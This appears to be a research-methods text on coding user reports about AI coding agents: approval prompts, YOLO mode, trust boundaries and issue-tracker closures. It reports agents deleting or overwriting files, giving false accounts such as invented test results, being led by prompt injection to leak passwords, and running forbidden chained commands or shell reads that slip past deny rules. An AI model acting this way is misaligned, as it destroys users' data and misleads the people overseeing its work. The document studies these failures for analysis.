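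A maintainer's comment gives a reason, but it may only be the quickest one to give. According to OpenClaw's account of its security work, its old process for handling advisories broke down at fifteen a day. The project responded with a written trust model, partly so that maintainers would have "something concrete to point at when closing bad reports". OpenClaw's security policy excludes, for example, reports whose only claim is that commands run on the host machine while the sandbox is off, because the project documents that as normal. When a maintainer closes a report as "by design", they may only have matched it to a list of exclusions. The closure is therefore good evidence of the policy but weak evidence of what the maintainer thought about that user's problem.

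Other records are even weaker evidence of motive. A merged change shows that someone with authority accepted it, and the commit message may explain why. If a change is unmerged and has no reply, the maintainers may have disagreed with it, lacked time, or not noticed it. A thumbs-up shows that a reader liked something in the post, but not necessarily the part under study.

Users also reveal their choices, because bug reports often list the writer's settings. A person who complains about a dangerous command may turn out to have been running in YOLO mode. The complaint can still be sincere, since some users switch only because they are tired of prompts. Users' descriptions of their own habits fall between stated opinions and revealed choices. One Reddit user wrote of their agent, "I ask it for confirmation before it makes any changes". Nobody checked this claim, and it may also describe an instruction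 to the model, which the harness doesn't enforce.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people should code the same batch of threads separately before they discuss any of them. The percentage of threads on which they agree can look better than it should, because two coders who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

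Here *p_o* is the share of threads on which the coders agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose that two coders read 100 threads and ask of each whether the first post requests more autonomy. The numbers here are invented.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
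|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Coder A: no | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The coders agree on 12 + 72 = 84 threads, so *p_o* is 0.84. Each says yes to a fifth of the threads. If they answered at random at that rate, both would say yes 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and no 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so *p_e* is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.50.

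That is poor, and the table shows why. Of the 28 threads that at least one coder marked as requests for autonomy, both coders marked only 12. Each would report that 20% of threads are requests for autonomy, but their lists of threads would be rather different. Any later claim about how maintainers answer such requests would depend on which coder's list was used.

Each field needs its own kappa, because coders will rarely disagree about who is speaking, and averaging that field with the other five could hide disagreement about "good wanted". The "good wanted" field allows two answers and kappa assumes one, so the simplest approach is to treat control, autonomy and safety as three yes-or-no questions. A high kappa still doesn't show that the codes are right. If both coders had read the third Aider comment as a plea for a safer agent, they would have agreed but missed what the change did.

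### The OpenClaw study

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*) coded security reports about OpenClaw from two public sources. They read all 358 issues with a security label on the project's GitHub tracker and kept the 180, about half, that described a concrete concern (137 closed and 43 open). From Reddit, they collected more than 25,000 posts published in 13 forums between January and July 2026. Two language models and then human readers reduced these to 162.

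The researchers matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw. A report could receive several labels if it described several problems. The 342 reports received 521 labels of 59 types.

| Group | Labels | Share | Typical concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | The agent or an outsider can do more than the owner allowed |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Chats, keys or files become visible to others |
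| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text influences what the agent does |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | Add-ons from strangers run with the agent's privileges |
| Secrets, network, resources, monitoring | 93 | 17.9% | Badly stored passwords, open connections, runaway costs, missing logs |

Akhond and colleagues' main conclusion is that these problems are recurring failures at trust boundaries, not isolated bugs. A trust boundary is a point where a system should stop assuming its input is reliable, or should check what the sender is allowed to do. An ordinary program treats an incoming email only as data, but an agent reads it alongside its owner's instructions. The agent may take a sentence in the email as a request, and can then choose a tool with far more access than the owner's task needed. Each of these steps may work as designed, but Akhond and colleagues argue that the harm comes from combining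 them, so they recommend limiting permissions for each action and checking an action before it runs.

The argument is plausible and consistent with the reports, but the coding doesn't prove it. The researchers assigned weakness labels to each report, then derived six agent-specific mechanisms from the overall pattern. They state that these mechanisms are not additional codes, so there is no count of how many reports involved, for example, an agent treating an email as an instruction.

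The percentages also give Reddit extra weight. Its posts received 329 labels, about two each, while the GitHub issues received 192, barely more than one each. Reddit supplied 47% of the reports but 63% of the labels. A post that lists everything wrong with a typical installation therefore counts more than a careful report of one flaw. Some posts warn about what might happen rather than report incidents, including the one whose sentence gave the paper its title, which describes what a malicious email *could* do. The researchers say they studied reported concerns and did not confirm that anyone could exploit them.

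OpenClaw's developers would dispute some of the boundaries. In their documentation, they assume one trust boundary for each gateway, the service through which the agent connects to its channels and tools, and they include a section on findings that are "not vulnerabilities by design". Akhond and colleagues draw further boundaries inside that one, between the model, its memory, its tools and the text it reads. A researcher can therefore label a report a boundary failure when a maintainer considers the behavior normal. Recording the maintainers' view in a separate column would help anyone reusing these labels to study disputes.

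The study also extracted 543 suggestions from the 1,787 comments on the 162 Reddit posts. Of these, 27% were about limiting what the agent can access, 17% about isolating it from the rest of the machine, and 10% about human approval and oversight. Asking the user first was therefore a minority recommendation even among people worried enough to comment on security. These are stated preferences from a self-selected group, and the study did not record how many commenters followed their own advice.

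The two annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.875 for the Reddit posts, 0.905 for the GitHub issues and 0.920 for the suggestions. These figures cover only the items they kept, so they don't measure how often the annotators disagreed about dropping 178 GitHub issues, the decision that shaped the data most.

It is also unclear what the kappas measure. The annotators agreed exactly on 95.1% of the Reddit posts, which with a kappa of 0.875 implies a chance agreement of about 61%. Two people choosing among dozens of weakness types would agree by chance far less often. The kappas probably measure agreement on some coarser judgment. If so, they are little help in deciding whether another team would assign the same 59 types.

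### How many posts did the filter miss?

Akhond and colleagues used two language models, GPT-OSS and Qwen-3, to filter 25,000 Reddit posts, with a prompt written to flag too many posts rather than miss relevant ones. They kept the 1,218 posts that both models flagged and read them all by hand. This deals well with false alarms, but it doesn't show how many relevant posts were among the roughly 24,000 that the filter discarded.

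To find out, the researchers read 200 random posts that both models had rejected. None was relevant, but a clean sample still leaves room for misses. If a share *p* of the rejected posts is relevant, the chance that *n* random posts include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

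With *n* = 200, the limit is about 1.5%, or 360 missed posts out of 24,000. That is more than twice the 162 that the study found. The true number may well be zero, but the audit can't show whether the filter caught everything or less than a third.

The researchers also tested each model, and the two combined, on samples of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts. These three tests add 300 unflagged posts to the earlier 200, and again none were relevant. Pooling all 500 lowers the limit to 0.6%, or about 144 posts.

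| Discarded posts read, none relevant | Upper limit on miss rate | Missed posts, at most | Share of relevant posts found, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 360 | 31% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 144 | 53% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 48 | 77% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 18 | 90% |

The paper reports 100% recall for the filter, where recall is the share of relevant posts it caught. This figure is fragile because the samples contained only 200 posts each. In the test of the combined filter, 8 of the 100 flagged posts were relevant. If one of the 100 unflagged posts had also been relevant, the paper's calculation would have given 8 out of 9, or 89%. But each unflagged post in the sample represents about 240 in the collection, so one miss would suggest about 240 missed posts and a real recall closer to 40%.

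Akhond and colleagues acknowledge that they audited only samples, and they reasonably call their counts lower bounds. The missing posts matter most for claims about proportions. If the models tended to miss posts without security vocabulary, such as a complaint that the agent messaged someone without asking, the true share of access problems could be higher than 35%.

Reading 4,000 discarded posts would take two people perhaps a week, and finding even one relevant post would raise the limit from 18 to about 28. Starting with the posts on which the two models disagreed would be more efficient, because a post that one model considered relevant is more likely to have been wrongly discarded than one that both rejected. The filter discarded the disputed posts too, but the main audit of 200 didn't include them. The researchers could read all the disputed posts and then draw a random sample from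 the rest.

The GitHub half of the study needs the same check. The researchers selected issues by the project's own security label and did not audit the issues without that label. Someone who complains that OpenClaw ran a command without asking may never call it a security problem, and the person or bot who labels the issue may not either.

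## Reading issues: what users report and what they ask for

Akhond and colleagues used a security label to find their GitHub issues. Zhong and colleagues selected their 290 reports by what had happened, or could have happened, to the user's files, and then worked out what had gone wrong.

### What the 290 reports contain

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11), a US government catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). Like other counts from trackers, these totals and the percentages below are not failure rates.

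The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents, in which harm definitely occurred; 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated an attack; and 83 weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated effect. In one incident, Anthropic's Cowork agent copied empty placeholders for 110 legal documents stored in iCloud and deleted the originals. The weaknesses include missing features, such as a way to hide a file of passwords from Codex. Anyone studying harm can leave out the weaknesses, but these contain much of the evidence about what users want.

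The researchers first read 100 of the reports and used them to define the harms and causes. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest by hand, and refined the definitions as they went. This is a sensible way to label many long threads, but they checked the agent against the same reports that had shaped the definitions, and they give no kappa. A difference as small as that between 130 and 147 reports could easily come from the labelling.

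The figures on harm cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each excludes reports where the answer was unknown. Overwriting was the most common harm, at 44%, such as when agents replaced working code with placeholders or cut files to zero bytes. Deletion made up 39% and leaked secrets 17%. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of reports. In the majority it stayed inside, so a sandbox that lets an agent write anywhere in the project would have done little to prevent it.

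Users lost all the affected data in 23% of cases and part of it in another 17%. In a further 29%, they recovered their files only with substantial effort. In 68% of reports the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Most users (83%) noticed the damage at once, but the reports can't include losses that users never noticed.

### Model, harness and user

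Zhong and colleagues trace each report to the model that chose the action, the harness that ran it, the user who reviewed it, or some combination. Model failures contributed to 168 reports, harness failures to 218 and user review to 105. These counts overlap, totaling 491 labels or about 1.7 per report, so they can't be read as shares of blame.

| Role | Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
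| Model | Wrong action | 130 | The agent deleted teaching materials it should have archived |
| Model | Instructions not followed | 56 | The agent committed code despite a written rule against it |
| Model | Prompt injection | 21 | Text planted in a web page led the agent to leak passwords |
| Harness | Guardrail failure | 147 | The agent used the shell to read a file that its built-in tool could not open |
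| Harness | Rigid policy | 130 | A sandbox blocked test programs, so users turned off every protection |
| User | Auto-approved | 80 | Gemini CLI tried to remove a Mac's developer tools in YOLO mode |
| User | Uninformative approval | 31 | A prompt showed only the first of two commands |

A rigid policy causes trouble because a harness sets its rules before the work starts, while the files an agent needs depend on the task. If the rules are loose, the agent can damage anything they let it change. In one report, the agent Cline replaced a whole file of credentials with a single new entry. If the rules are tight, they block legitimate work, and the user switches off a protection to get past them. The protection is then still off when the agent later makes a mistake. The "rigid policy" label covers both situations, so the count of 130 reports doesn't show whether users want tighter or looser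 rules. To find out, a researcher would have to reread the reports and sort them into the two groups.

Users usually turn on auto-approval, or YOLO mode, after repeated prompts about harmless actions (the researchers mention hundreds per session). They read and approve the first few, and learn that the answer is nearly always yes. Once the mode is on, nobody reviews a destructive command before it runs. Security specialists already used the term "approval fatigue" for something similar, in which attackers send login requests until the victim accepts one.

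Only 80 of the 290 reports carry the auto-approval label. Some users probably didn't mention their settings, so the true number may be higher, but switching off prompts was clearly not the only cause of the reported problems.

Uninformative prompts fail even when users still read them. The text of a command often doesn't show which files it will change, and the display can make this worse. In one Claude Code report, the dialog scrolled the model's reasoning out of view before the user could read it. In another, notifications about pending approvals left out the tool name and the command. The two user labels were applied 111 times across 105 reports, so six reports have both.

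### The user who wanted the agent to delete files

Zhong and colleagues' clearest example of a restrictive rule backfiring is the case of a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The original thread is less clear. In *Help needed asap!*, Jonneal3 wrote that the agent had started deleting the app and that Cursor shut down when they clicked stop. The chat history and restore points were gone, and nothing had been pushed to GitHub yet. Someone suggested checking the editor's own file history, but it was empty. Another participant, who later said they didn't work for Cursor's developer, listed the conditions normally needed for the agent to do this, including having auto-run on and delete protection off. Jonneal3 replied, "I want it to delete files", explaining that the agent so often created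 duplicates.

That reply strongly suggests that delete protection was off, but Jonneal3 never confirmed it. The protection would not have helped if the agent deleted the project through the terminal. In a later case, *Cursor deleted all my files and programs on windows 2 times*, Cursor's staff explained that delete protection covers only the built-in tools, so terminal commands can bypass it. The user who started *Cursor Deleted my D Drive* lost more than 350 GB with both of Cursor's file protections on.

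Jonneal3's subsequent request is more useful evidence. They asked Cursor for restore points that would survive a crash and stay available for days, rather than for stricter protection. On the coding sheet, this counts as a request for both autonomy and safety, because a user who can reliably undo a deletion has much less reason to approve each one beforehand.

The list of 290 reports also includes a blog post about Cursor deleting 90% of a project during an auto-run session with delete protection off. The researchers removed duplicate reports of the same event, so they presumably judged that the two reports describe different accidents. The two accounts are similar enough that anyone reusing the data should check this.

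### Two opposite complaints

Users complain that agents ask for approval too often, and also that they don't ask when they should. By a rough count of Zhong and colleagues' one-line summaries, at least 21 reports concern too many prompts, usually after the user had already given permission. In about ten, the agent acted without an approval the user had good reason to expect.

The 21 issues do not necessarily show that users want agents to have more autonomy. Fourteen of them concern Codex, and 8 of those 14 mention Windows, where Codex repeatedly failed to honour permissions that users had granted. These users had found a bug, and most of them would presumably have complained whatever they thought about prompts in general.

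**Codex.** Two threads on OpenAI's forum illustrate the two complaints. In one, *Codex VSCode Extension*, a user had chosen "Agent (full access)", which OpenAI described as working without approval. Codex still asked before every change, and the user couldn't see the change they were approving. The post received nine likes, and by early March 2026 the thread had 27 replies and nearly 34,000 views.

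*Approval only showing start of command* reports that Codex's approval prompt displayed only the first of two joined commands. The user had private data on the computer and had set Codex to ask whenever it needed more access. After noticing that the requests looked oddly simple, the user confirmed the problem by having Codex request a harmless pair of commands. By late January 2026, the thread had one reply and 255 views.

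The second fault is worse for anyone who relies on prompts, because it leads them to approve commands they have never seen, and it goes unnoticed unless someone checks. The first fault interrupts everyone it affects, which probably explains much of the difference in view counts. A researcher who ranked complaints by attention would put the second fault near the bottom, even though it is more dangerous.

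In issue 6527, a user had allowed Claude Code to run shell commands in general but wanted it to ask before deleting anything. It deleted without asking. Anthropic documents that ask rules take priority over allow rules, so the user was complaining that Claude Code did not work as documented. The issue had 17 upvotes and 18 comments, and had been open since August 2025 without a fix, according to Yurukusa in *This Claude Code Bug Has 17 Upvotes and 18 Comments*.

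Comment counts need some care here because at least one of the comments may come from a program. In *6 Claude Code Permission Traps I Found Answering GitHub Issues This Week*, Yurukusa writes that an AI had answered 57 of the project's issues in one week, including this one. Yurukusa was also promoting a set of ready-made fixes.

In the same week, users also reported the opposite problem, permission prompts they thought they had turned off. One user had allowed a harmless Git command, but the model added an option that the rule didn't cover, so the prompt returned. Another had switched off permission checks and still got prompts for certain protected folders. Yurukusa describes that behaviour as intentional but undocumented, and reports that Anthropic had confirmed a fix was coming.

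In Cursor, a single fault can cause both too many prompts and too few. Users can write a hook, a script that runs before an action and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". *beforeShellExecution hook permissions (allow/ask) ignored* reports that Cursor followed its own list of allowed commands instead. It prompted for commands that weren't on the list even when the hook returned "allow", and ran commands that were on the list even when the hook returned "ask". Coding this user as wanting more prompts or fewer would be inaccurate, because they wanted Cursor to follow their script.

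In *Hook ASK output not stopping agent*, a user had written a hook to make Cursor ask before destructive changes to a database, but Cursor made the changes without waiting for an answer. A staff member said an update had probably broken the feature and passed the report to the developers. Someone later confirmed the fault in version 2.4.5. By March 2026 Cursor had reached version 2.6.19, and staff replied to *beforeShellExecution returns permission* (2026) that "ask" didn't work for any shell command. Only "deny" was reliable, so users who wanted to be consulted could only block a command or let it run without being asked. Staff had no date for a fix.

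**Antigravity** is Google's code editor built around agents. In February 2026 a user posted *[Feature Request] True YOLO Mode* (2026), which received two likes, asking for one setting that would remove every confirmation. Despite its title, most of the post describes a fault. The user had already chosen "Turbo" and "Always Proceed", but Antigravity kept prompting. Google replied that it would file a feature request and had escalated the issue for investigation. In *[Bug] Antigravity still ask permission even command is already on allowed list*, which had five likes, a staff member confirmed seeing the same behaviour.

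Other Antigravity users wanted tighter control. In *[Feedback/Bug] Permission Implicit Coverage*, a user wanted the agent to read files freely but always ask before changing them. Antigravity's write permission also covered reading, which made it harder to set the two separately.

Maintainers can misread complaints too. In *How many times do we need to see the correction*, a Cursor user complained that commands failed in the sandbox and then ran again with full permissions. Staff explained how to reduce prompts by listing trusted commands. The user replied, "This is not an allowlist issue. I am approving the commands." They wanted their approval to take effect the first time. A researcher who classified the complaint from the staff reply alone would have recorded a request for fewer prompts.

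### What tired users ask for

A Cursor user gave the clearest account of approval fatigue in these threads, arguing that *"Ask Every Time" is the opposite of safe*. After clicking "Run" 50 times, the user wrote, people stop reading. The user compared this to forced password changes, which lead people to choose simpler passwords. They wanted Cursor to run commands from a trusted list, have a small model check each action's risk and whether it could be undone, and alert people only to the exceptions.

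This is one person's theory about other people, but it fits the behaviour in several reports. One Claude Code user repeatedly approved deleting configuration files without reading the prompts. Anthropic has described the same habit and reported that users accept 93% of prompts. The proposal also resembles Claude Code's auto mode, which began as a research preview in March 2026 and became available to all users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

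Most of the other requests are for narrower permissions:

- In *Temporary command permission*, a Cursor user wanted to approve a command for an hour or a day, with a button to revoke the permission. Risky commands would still prompt every time. Staff called the idea well thought out and passed it on.
- In *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls*, another Cursor user wanted to choose, in the prompt itself, whether an approval applied to the session, the project or everywhere. Staff replied that Cursor already had some of this elsewhere, but that users couldn't yet choose the scope in the prompt.
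- In *How do you guys work with Codex in auto-approval mode?*, a Codex user complained that automatic approval granted each permission only once, so the same request kept coming back. They wanted to approve certain types of command for good.

yush_g, in *Yolo Mode for Read-only Commands?*, asked Cursor for an option that would approve commands that only read files and prompt for anything that might write. The answer was that no such option existed. The conversation then turned to how to approve everything, which Cursor did allow, and yush_g had apparently been doing that already. In a survey of settings, this person would have counted as someone who chose full autonomy.

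### Do users prefer autonomy to safety?

Users who switch off prompts give up a safeguard for speed, but this shows that they care more about autonomy than safety only if the prompts offered real protection and the users turned down a better option. In the threads, often neither condition holds.

People lose little safety by turning off approval prompts that don't show what they are approving. The Codex user with full access had asked for uninterrupted work from the start, but the prompt they wanted to remove also didn't show the change. Users who know that a prompt may hide half of a command have a similar reason to distrust it, and they may turn prompts off because they think the prompts are poor.

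The range of settings matters as much. A user who can choose only between constant prompts and none may choose none, even if they would prefer something in between. Users of several products lacked a middle option. The user yush_g found no read-only auto-approval in Cursor, whose hooks also couldn't prompt for approval. In Codex issue 14399, a user wanted a mode between the default, which they found too restrictive, and full access, which they found too permissive.

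Seven of the 290 summaries that Zhong and colleagues list describe a request for a feature or new controls. Three of these requests are for narrower or temporary approvals, and the other four are for more protection, such as warning labels on destructive commands or a way to lock a file. None is for removing prompts altogether. However, the researchers were looking for file damage and related flaws, so requests for more autonomy would seldom have met their criteria.

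Some users ask for full autonomy and say they know what it involves. The Antigravity user who wanted "True YOLO Mode" argued that "power users who understand the risks" should be able to opt in. The user who posted *Auto execution set to “always proceed” does not behave as expected* also claimed to understand the risks and Google's caution, and wanted Google either to offer an unrestricted mode or to stop calling the existing one "Always proceed". In *feat(opencode): add /yolo toggle for auto-approving permissions*, OpenCode contributor salema97 wrote code to let power users skip repetitive dialogs for a session.

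There is no good reason to assume that these users are confused. Someone working on a disposable project with good backups may lose very little if an agent deletes it, and may save hours by not supervising the agent. One participant in Jonneal3's thread kept the whole project folder on a cloud drive with version history, which would limit the damage from most deletions. Some users also turn down a working alternative, which is better evidence of a preference than complaints about broken prompts. In the Codex discussion of auto-approval, one person explained how to write narrow rules but preferred the automatic reviewer because it needed less involvement and had caused them no serious problems.

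Requests for undo are also consistent with this reading, since a user may value safety and still want to give it as little attention as possible. Jonneal3, for example, wanted restore points partly so that the agent could keep deleting files.

It is harder to tell whether users know which risks they are accepting. A user can know that agents sometimes delete files without knowing that a setting called "File-Deletion Protection" doesn't apply to the terminal. The user in *Cursor Deleted my D Drive* had both protections on and reasonably expected them to prevent this kind of loss, so the risk they had accepted was much smaller than the one they faced. After more than 15 hours of recovery work, they had still lost 19 days of files that weren't in a repository.

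After a user reported similar losses in *Cursor deleted all my files and programs on windows 2 times*, Cursor advised turning off auto-run so that the agent would ask before every terminal command. This was probably the best protection available at the time, but it brings back the stream of prompts that the user in *"Ask Every Time" is the opposite of safe* could no longer read.

The threads suggest that many users want fewer prompts and more say over which actions trigger them, and that some want no prompts at all. The threads don't show how large each group is. A researcher can estimate this better by recording, for every user who chose auto-approval, which other settings the product offered at the time and whether they worked. Choosing auto-approval over a working middle option is decent evidence that a user valued autonomy more, but if there was no such option, the choice mostly shows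 that the user disliked the prompts.

### Undoing changes instead of approving commands

Zhong and colleagues propose to move much of the protection into the file system, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. Their prototype, YoloFS, stages an agent's changes, holding them apart from the real files until the user accepts them. It takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can check what changed and undo it if something looks wrong. It also asks the user for permission when a command tries to open a sensitive file, and the answer can become a rule for the rest of the run. Asking first matters most for secrets, because nobody can undo a leak. The researchers ran Claude Code with YoloFS on the same two sets of tasks they had given the unmodified agents. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks with destructive commands. In the other 3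 it accepted the damage as part of the job (in one case, a deployment script had deleted the source folder), but the changes were still staged, so the user could have rejected them. On the 112 routine tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time with an average of 0.4 permission requests, compared with 98% and 0.9 for Claude Code alone. Those 0.4 requests don't include the final review, so YoloFS moves some of the user's work to the end of the session. The experiments didn't test whether a tired user would spot a deleted folder in that final list of changes.

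## Reading rejected proposals: when a closed thread is a decision

Many requests for narrower approvals or stricter safeguards are closed without any change to the product. In some cases a maintainer read the request and turned it down. In others nobody replied, and a bot closed the thread after a few weeks. Only the first kind is a refusal, though GitHub shows both as closed.

### How much a closure reveals

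The table ranks five endings by how much each reveals about a refusal.

| How the thread ended | What to look for | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Declined with a reason | A maintainer's comment about the proposal itself, naming a cost, a principle or an alternative | The project's answer on that date, and the grounds it gave in public |
| Declined without a reason | A maintainer's account closed the thread, with no link to another thread or change | Somebody with authority didn't want it, but the objection could be to the idea, the code or the contributor |
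| Superseded | A link to another pull request, and whether that one merged | The maintainers preferred another version |
| Duplicate | A link to an older thread, and whether a person or a program made the match | Two threads looked alike, and any answer is in the older one |
| Closed for inactivity | A "stale" label, a warning about a time limit, a bot's account | Nobody acted before the limit ran out |

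A superseded pull request can be more informative than an unexplained refusal if the maintainers merged the linked replacement, because the merge shows that they wanted the change in some form.

Researchers should check which account closed a thread before interpreting the closing reason, because bots can also select "not planned". If the person who opened the thread closed it, they may have found a workaround or lost interest, so the closure counts as a withdrawal unless a maintainer had already said no, as happened with the Aider proposal.

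A thread may also be in the wrong tracker. In *Feature Request*, JamesR404v2 asked the Codex team for lists of commands to allow and deny, so that harmless commands would run freely and destructive ones would still need approval. They apparently posted this in another project's tracker, where a closure would not be evidence of OpenAI's view of the idea.

### Automatic closing in the Claude Code tracker

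The article *Claude Code's 32K Issue Tracker Tells a Story Anthropic Probably Doesn't Love* reports that Claude Code's tracker had about 26,000 closed issues in March 2026. Bots had marked 9,990 of these as duplicates and closed another 3,092 as stale. Together, these made up about 49% of the closed issues.

The original analysis, *Claude Code Issue Tracker* (azkore, 2026), counts 10,069 duplicates and 3,147 stale issues among 26,792 closures, or 49.3%. These numbers are slightly higher than the article's, probably because the article used an earlier version of the analysis. It also quotes a line that the current version doesn't contain. The difference is too small to matter, but the article also suggests that a person may have handled the other 51%, which the analysis doesn't support.

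azkore treats 49% as the lower end of a range that runs to 71%. The upper estimate adds 5,502 issues labelled "autoclose" and 918 labelled "invalid", then subtracts about 604 that carry more than one of these labels. The true figure is probably nearer the top, because spot checks found that bots both apply the "autoclose" label and close the issues.

Claude did the research and writing for this analysis, and azkore asked the questions. Claude counted labels but didn't look up which account had closed each issue. Looking up all 26,792 issues would have exceeded GitHub's limits for a single session, but a random sample of 400 would have been accurate to within about 5 percentage points.

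One bot uses a Claude model to compare every new issue with older ones and posts a comment listing possible duplicates. Another closes the issue three days later unless the issue's author gives that comment a thumbs-down. A third marks issues as stale after 14 days without activity and closes them 14 days after that. A fourth locks closed issues after seven days, so nobody can comment on them.

Together, these programs can spread reports of one unfixed bug across several closed issues. Someone reports the bug, and the first program finds a similar older report. The new issue closes after three days and locks a week later. The bug is still there, so someone files another report, which the program may match to the locked one. Comments and votes are split among the threads, so no single thread gets much attention.

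azkore's example is a bug that made Claude Code lose the names users had given their sessions. Users filed at least 12 issues about it and related faults. By 14 March, seven of the 12 were closed: four as duplicates, one as stale and two with no cause listed. No known Anthropic employee had commented on any of them, though one had replied to a related issue and promised to raise it with the team.

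Threads about session names were closed seven times, but nobody publicly refused to fix the bug. Counting closures as refusals would therefore wrongly attribute seven refusals to Anthropic. One user reported that a new version had fixed the bug and that another version, about three hours later, had brought it back.

The same mistake across the whole tracker would count 26,792 issues as refusals. On the upper estimate, bots closed about 19,000 of those issues. The remaining 7,800 or so include bugs that Anthropic fixed and issues that users closed themselves, so the number of real refusals must be lower still.

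Automatic closing can also create misleading patterns. Issues with at least 10 thumbs-up are exempt from closure for inactivity, so popular requests tend to stay open while unpopular ones close. This would happen even if nobody at Anthropic read the requests, so the pattern is not evidence that the company pays attention to votes. The exemption may also help explain why issue 6527, the complaint that Claude Code deleted files without asking, stayed open for months with 17 upvotes.

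When a thread was closed as a duplicate, the researcher should follow the link to the older thread and record how it ended. If a maintainer answered there, the answer probably covers both threads. If the older thread is also a duplicate, the researcher has to keep following the links. If the last thread closed for inactivity, the chain contains no decision.

**Other projects' bots.** OpenClaw's triage bot, ClawSweeper, may close a thread for five reasons, according to Remote OpenClaw's *How ClawSweeper Closes OpenClaw Issues Without Closing the Wrong Things*. The project may already have made the change, the bug may no longer occur, the text may be too incoherent to act on, or the issue may be more than 60 days old with too little information. The fifth reason, that the feature belongs in an add-on rather than OpenClaw itself, is the only one that involves a judgment about what the product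 should do.

Pi, the agent framework underneath OpenClaw, automatically closes new issues and pull requests from contributors who haven't yet shown that they can submit useful work. According to MyClaw's newsletter, Pi's maintainers introduced the rule after receiving 30 to 50 AI-generated issues a day. A newcomer's request for an approval prompt would therefore be closed even if the maintainers liked the idea.

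### What Next.js found in its old issues

Next.js, a framework for building websites, tried closing issues by age and found that it worked badly. *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) explains that in January 2025 the project had 3,109 open issues and began closing those with no activity for two years, later 18 months. By August 2026 the number had fallen to 2,244, but the maintainers had also lost reports they should have kept, because an old issue might describe a bug somebody had already fixed or a real one that nobody had revisited. Claude Code's limit is 28 days, roughly a twentieth of Next.js's 18 months.

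The maintainers then had an AI agent investigate every issue in the backlog for about half an hour each, and they reviewed its evidence before closing anything. The project closed 1,462 issues in about three weeks, some of them outside this review.

| Reason | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already fixed | 543 | 37% |
| Duplicate | 278 | 19% |
| Expected behaviour | 237 | 16% |
| No longer reproducible | 89 | 6% |
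| Unsupported or obsolete | 66 | 5% |
| Other | 249 | 17% |

Only the "expected behaviour" category, about one issue in six, clearly resembles a refusal. The share could be higher for agent frameworks, where users often object to defaults that work as intended, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to Claude Code. They do show that issues left silent for a long time can have many different outcomes.

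Users reopened only three of the issues, which somewhat reassures Hernanz but is weak evidence that the other decisions were right. Users have 14 days to object, and some issues had been closed for less time than that when the project counted how many were reopened. Someone who reported a bug years ago may also have stopped reading the notifications.

Next.js now lets agents close up to 25 of the clearest cases a week without a maintainer. When two agents agree, the second one chooses the reason and writes the closing comment. A well-argued explanation at the end of a thread may therefore come from an agent, so the coding sheet should record who wrote it.

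### A dispute over deny rules

In March 2026 Anthropic turned down a report of a flaw in Claude Code's deny rules. Claude Code checked only the start of a chained command against the rules, so a forbidden command could run if it came later in the chain. The argument that followed was about what a user may expect from a deny rule.

*The Receipt Was Lying* (Rowan, 2026), a blog post written partly in the voice of an AI agent, gives the fullest account. The agent's operator, John, sent the report to Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme. The post also lists a feature request, issue 37662, and John's pull request 36645, which contained a script to check every part of a chain. Because Claude Code's source is closed, John could offer the script only as an add-on and could not change the permission check itself.

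About two weeks earlier, another user had filed issue 31523, which Rowan describes as the same weakness affecting allow rules. That user was getting too many prompts. The two people wanted nearly opposite things from Claude Code, but both had found that their rules did not apply properly to chained commands.

Anthropic closed John's report as "Informative", a status for reports that don't call for a fix. Its reply is known only from the reporter's side. Rowan quotes it with a gap in the middle, and *First-token-only flaw in Claude Code permissions (triage bot too)* (Apylon777, 2026), apparently written by John himself, describes the same outcome. In Rowan's quotation, Anthropic calls deny rules "a convenience mechanism to constrain well-intentioned agent actions" and says they are not a barrier against commands built to get around them. Users who need a hard limit should enforce it through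 the operating system or a sandbox.

This position is reasonable. Many different commands can have the same effect, so Anthropic could improve the matching for years and still miss some of them. If it called the rules a security boundary, users might rely on them for protection that only a sandbox can give.

John replied that he had not described an attack. Claude habitually chains commands, he said, so the rule failed during ordinary work. This seems right, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own description. If deny rules exist to constrain a well-intentioned agent, they failed to do so in the case John reported.

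He also argued that the operating system would not have helped. The command he had banned deletes files in the project that Git isn't tracking. The agent needs write access to the project, so a typical sandbox would allow the deletion. Claude Code's sandbox was optional that spring, so a user who had only written deny rules didn't have one.

Rowan's post also includes an argument against John. Rowan concedes that a sandbox is more robust and that Anthropic's position is not wrong on the merits, and blames the documentation for not telling users about the limitation. According to theorydelta's field guide, the manual also described certain rules as "aware of shell operators", the symbols that join commands. The guide calls this false, citing a user's issue report against version 2.1.51. A user who had read the manual carefully might have expected more from the rules than one who hadn't.

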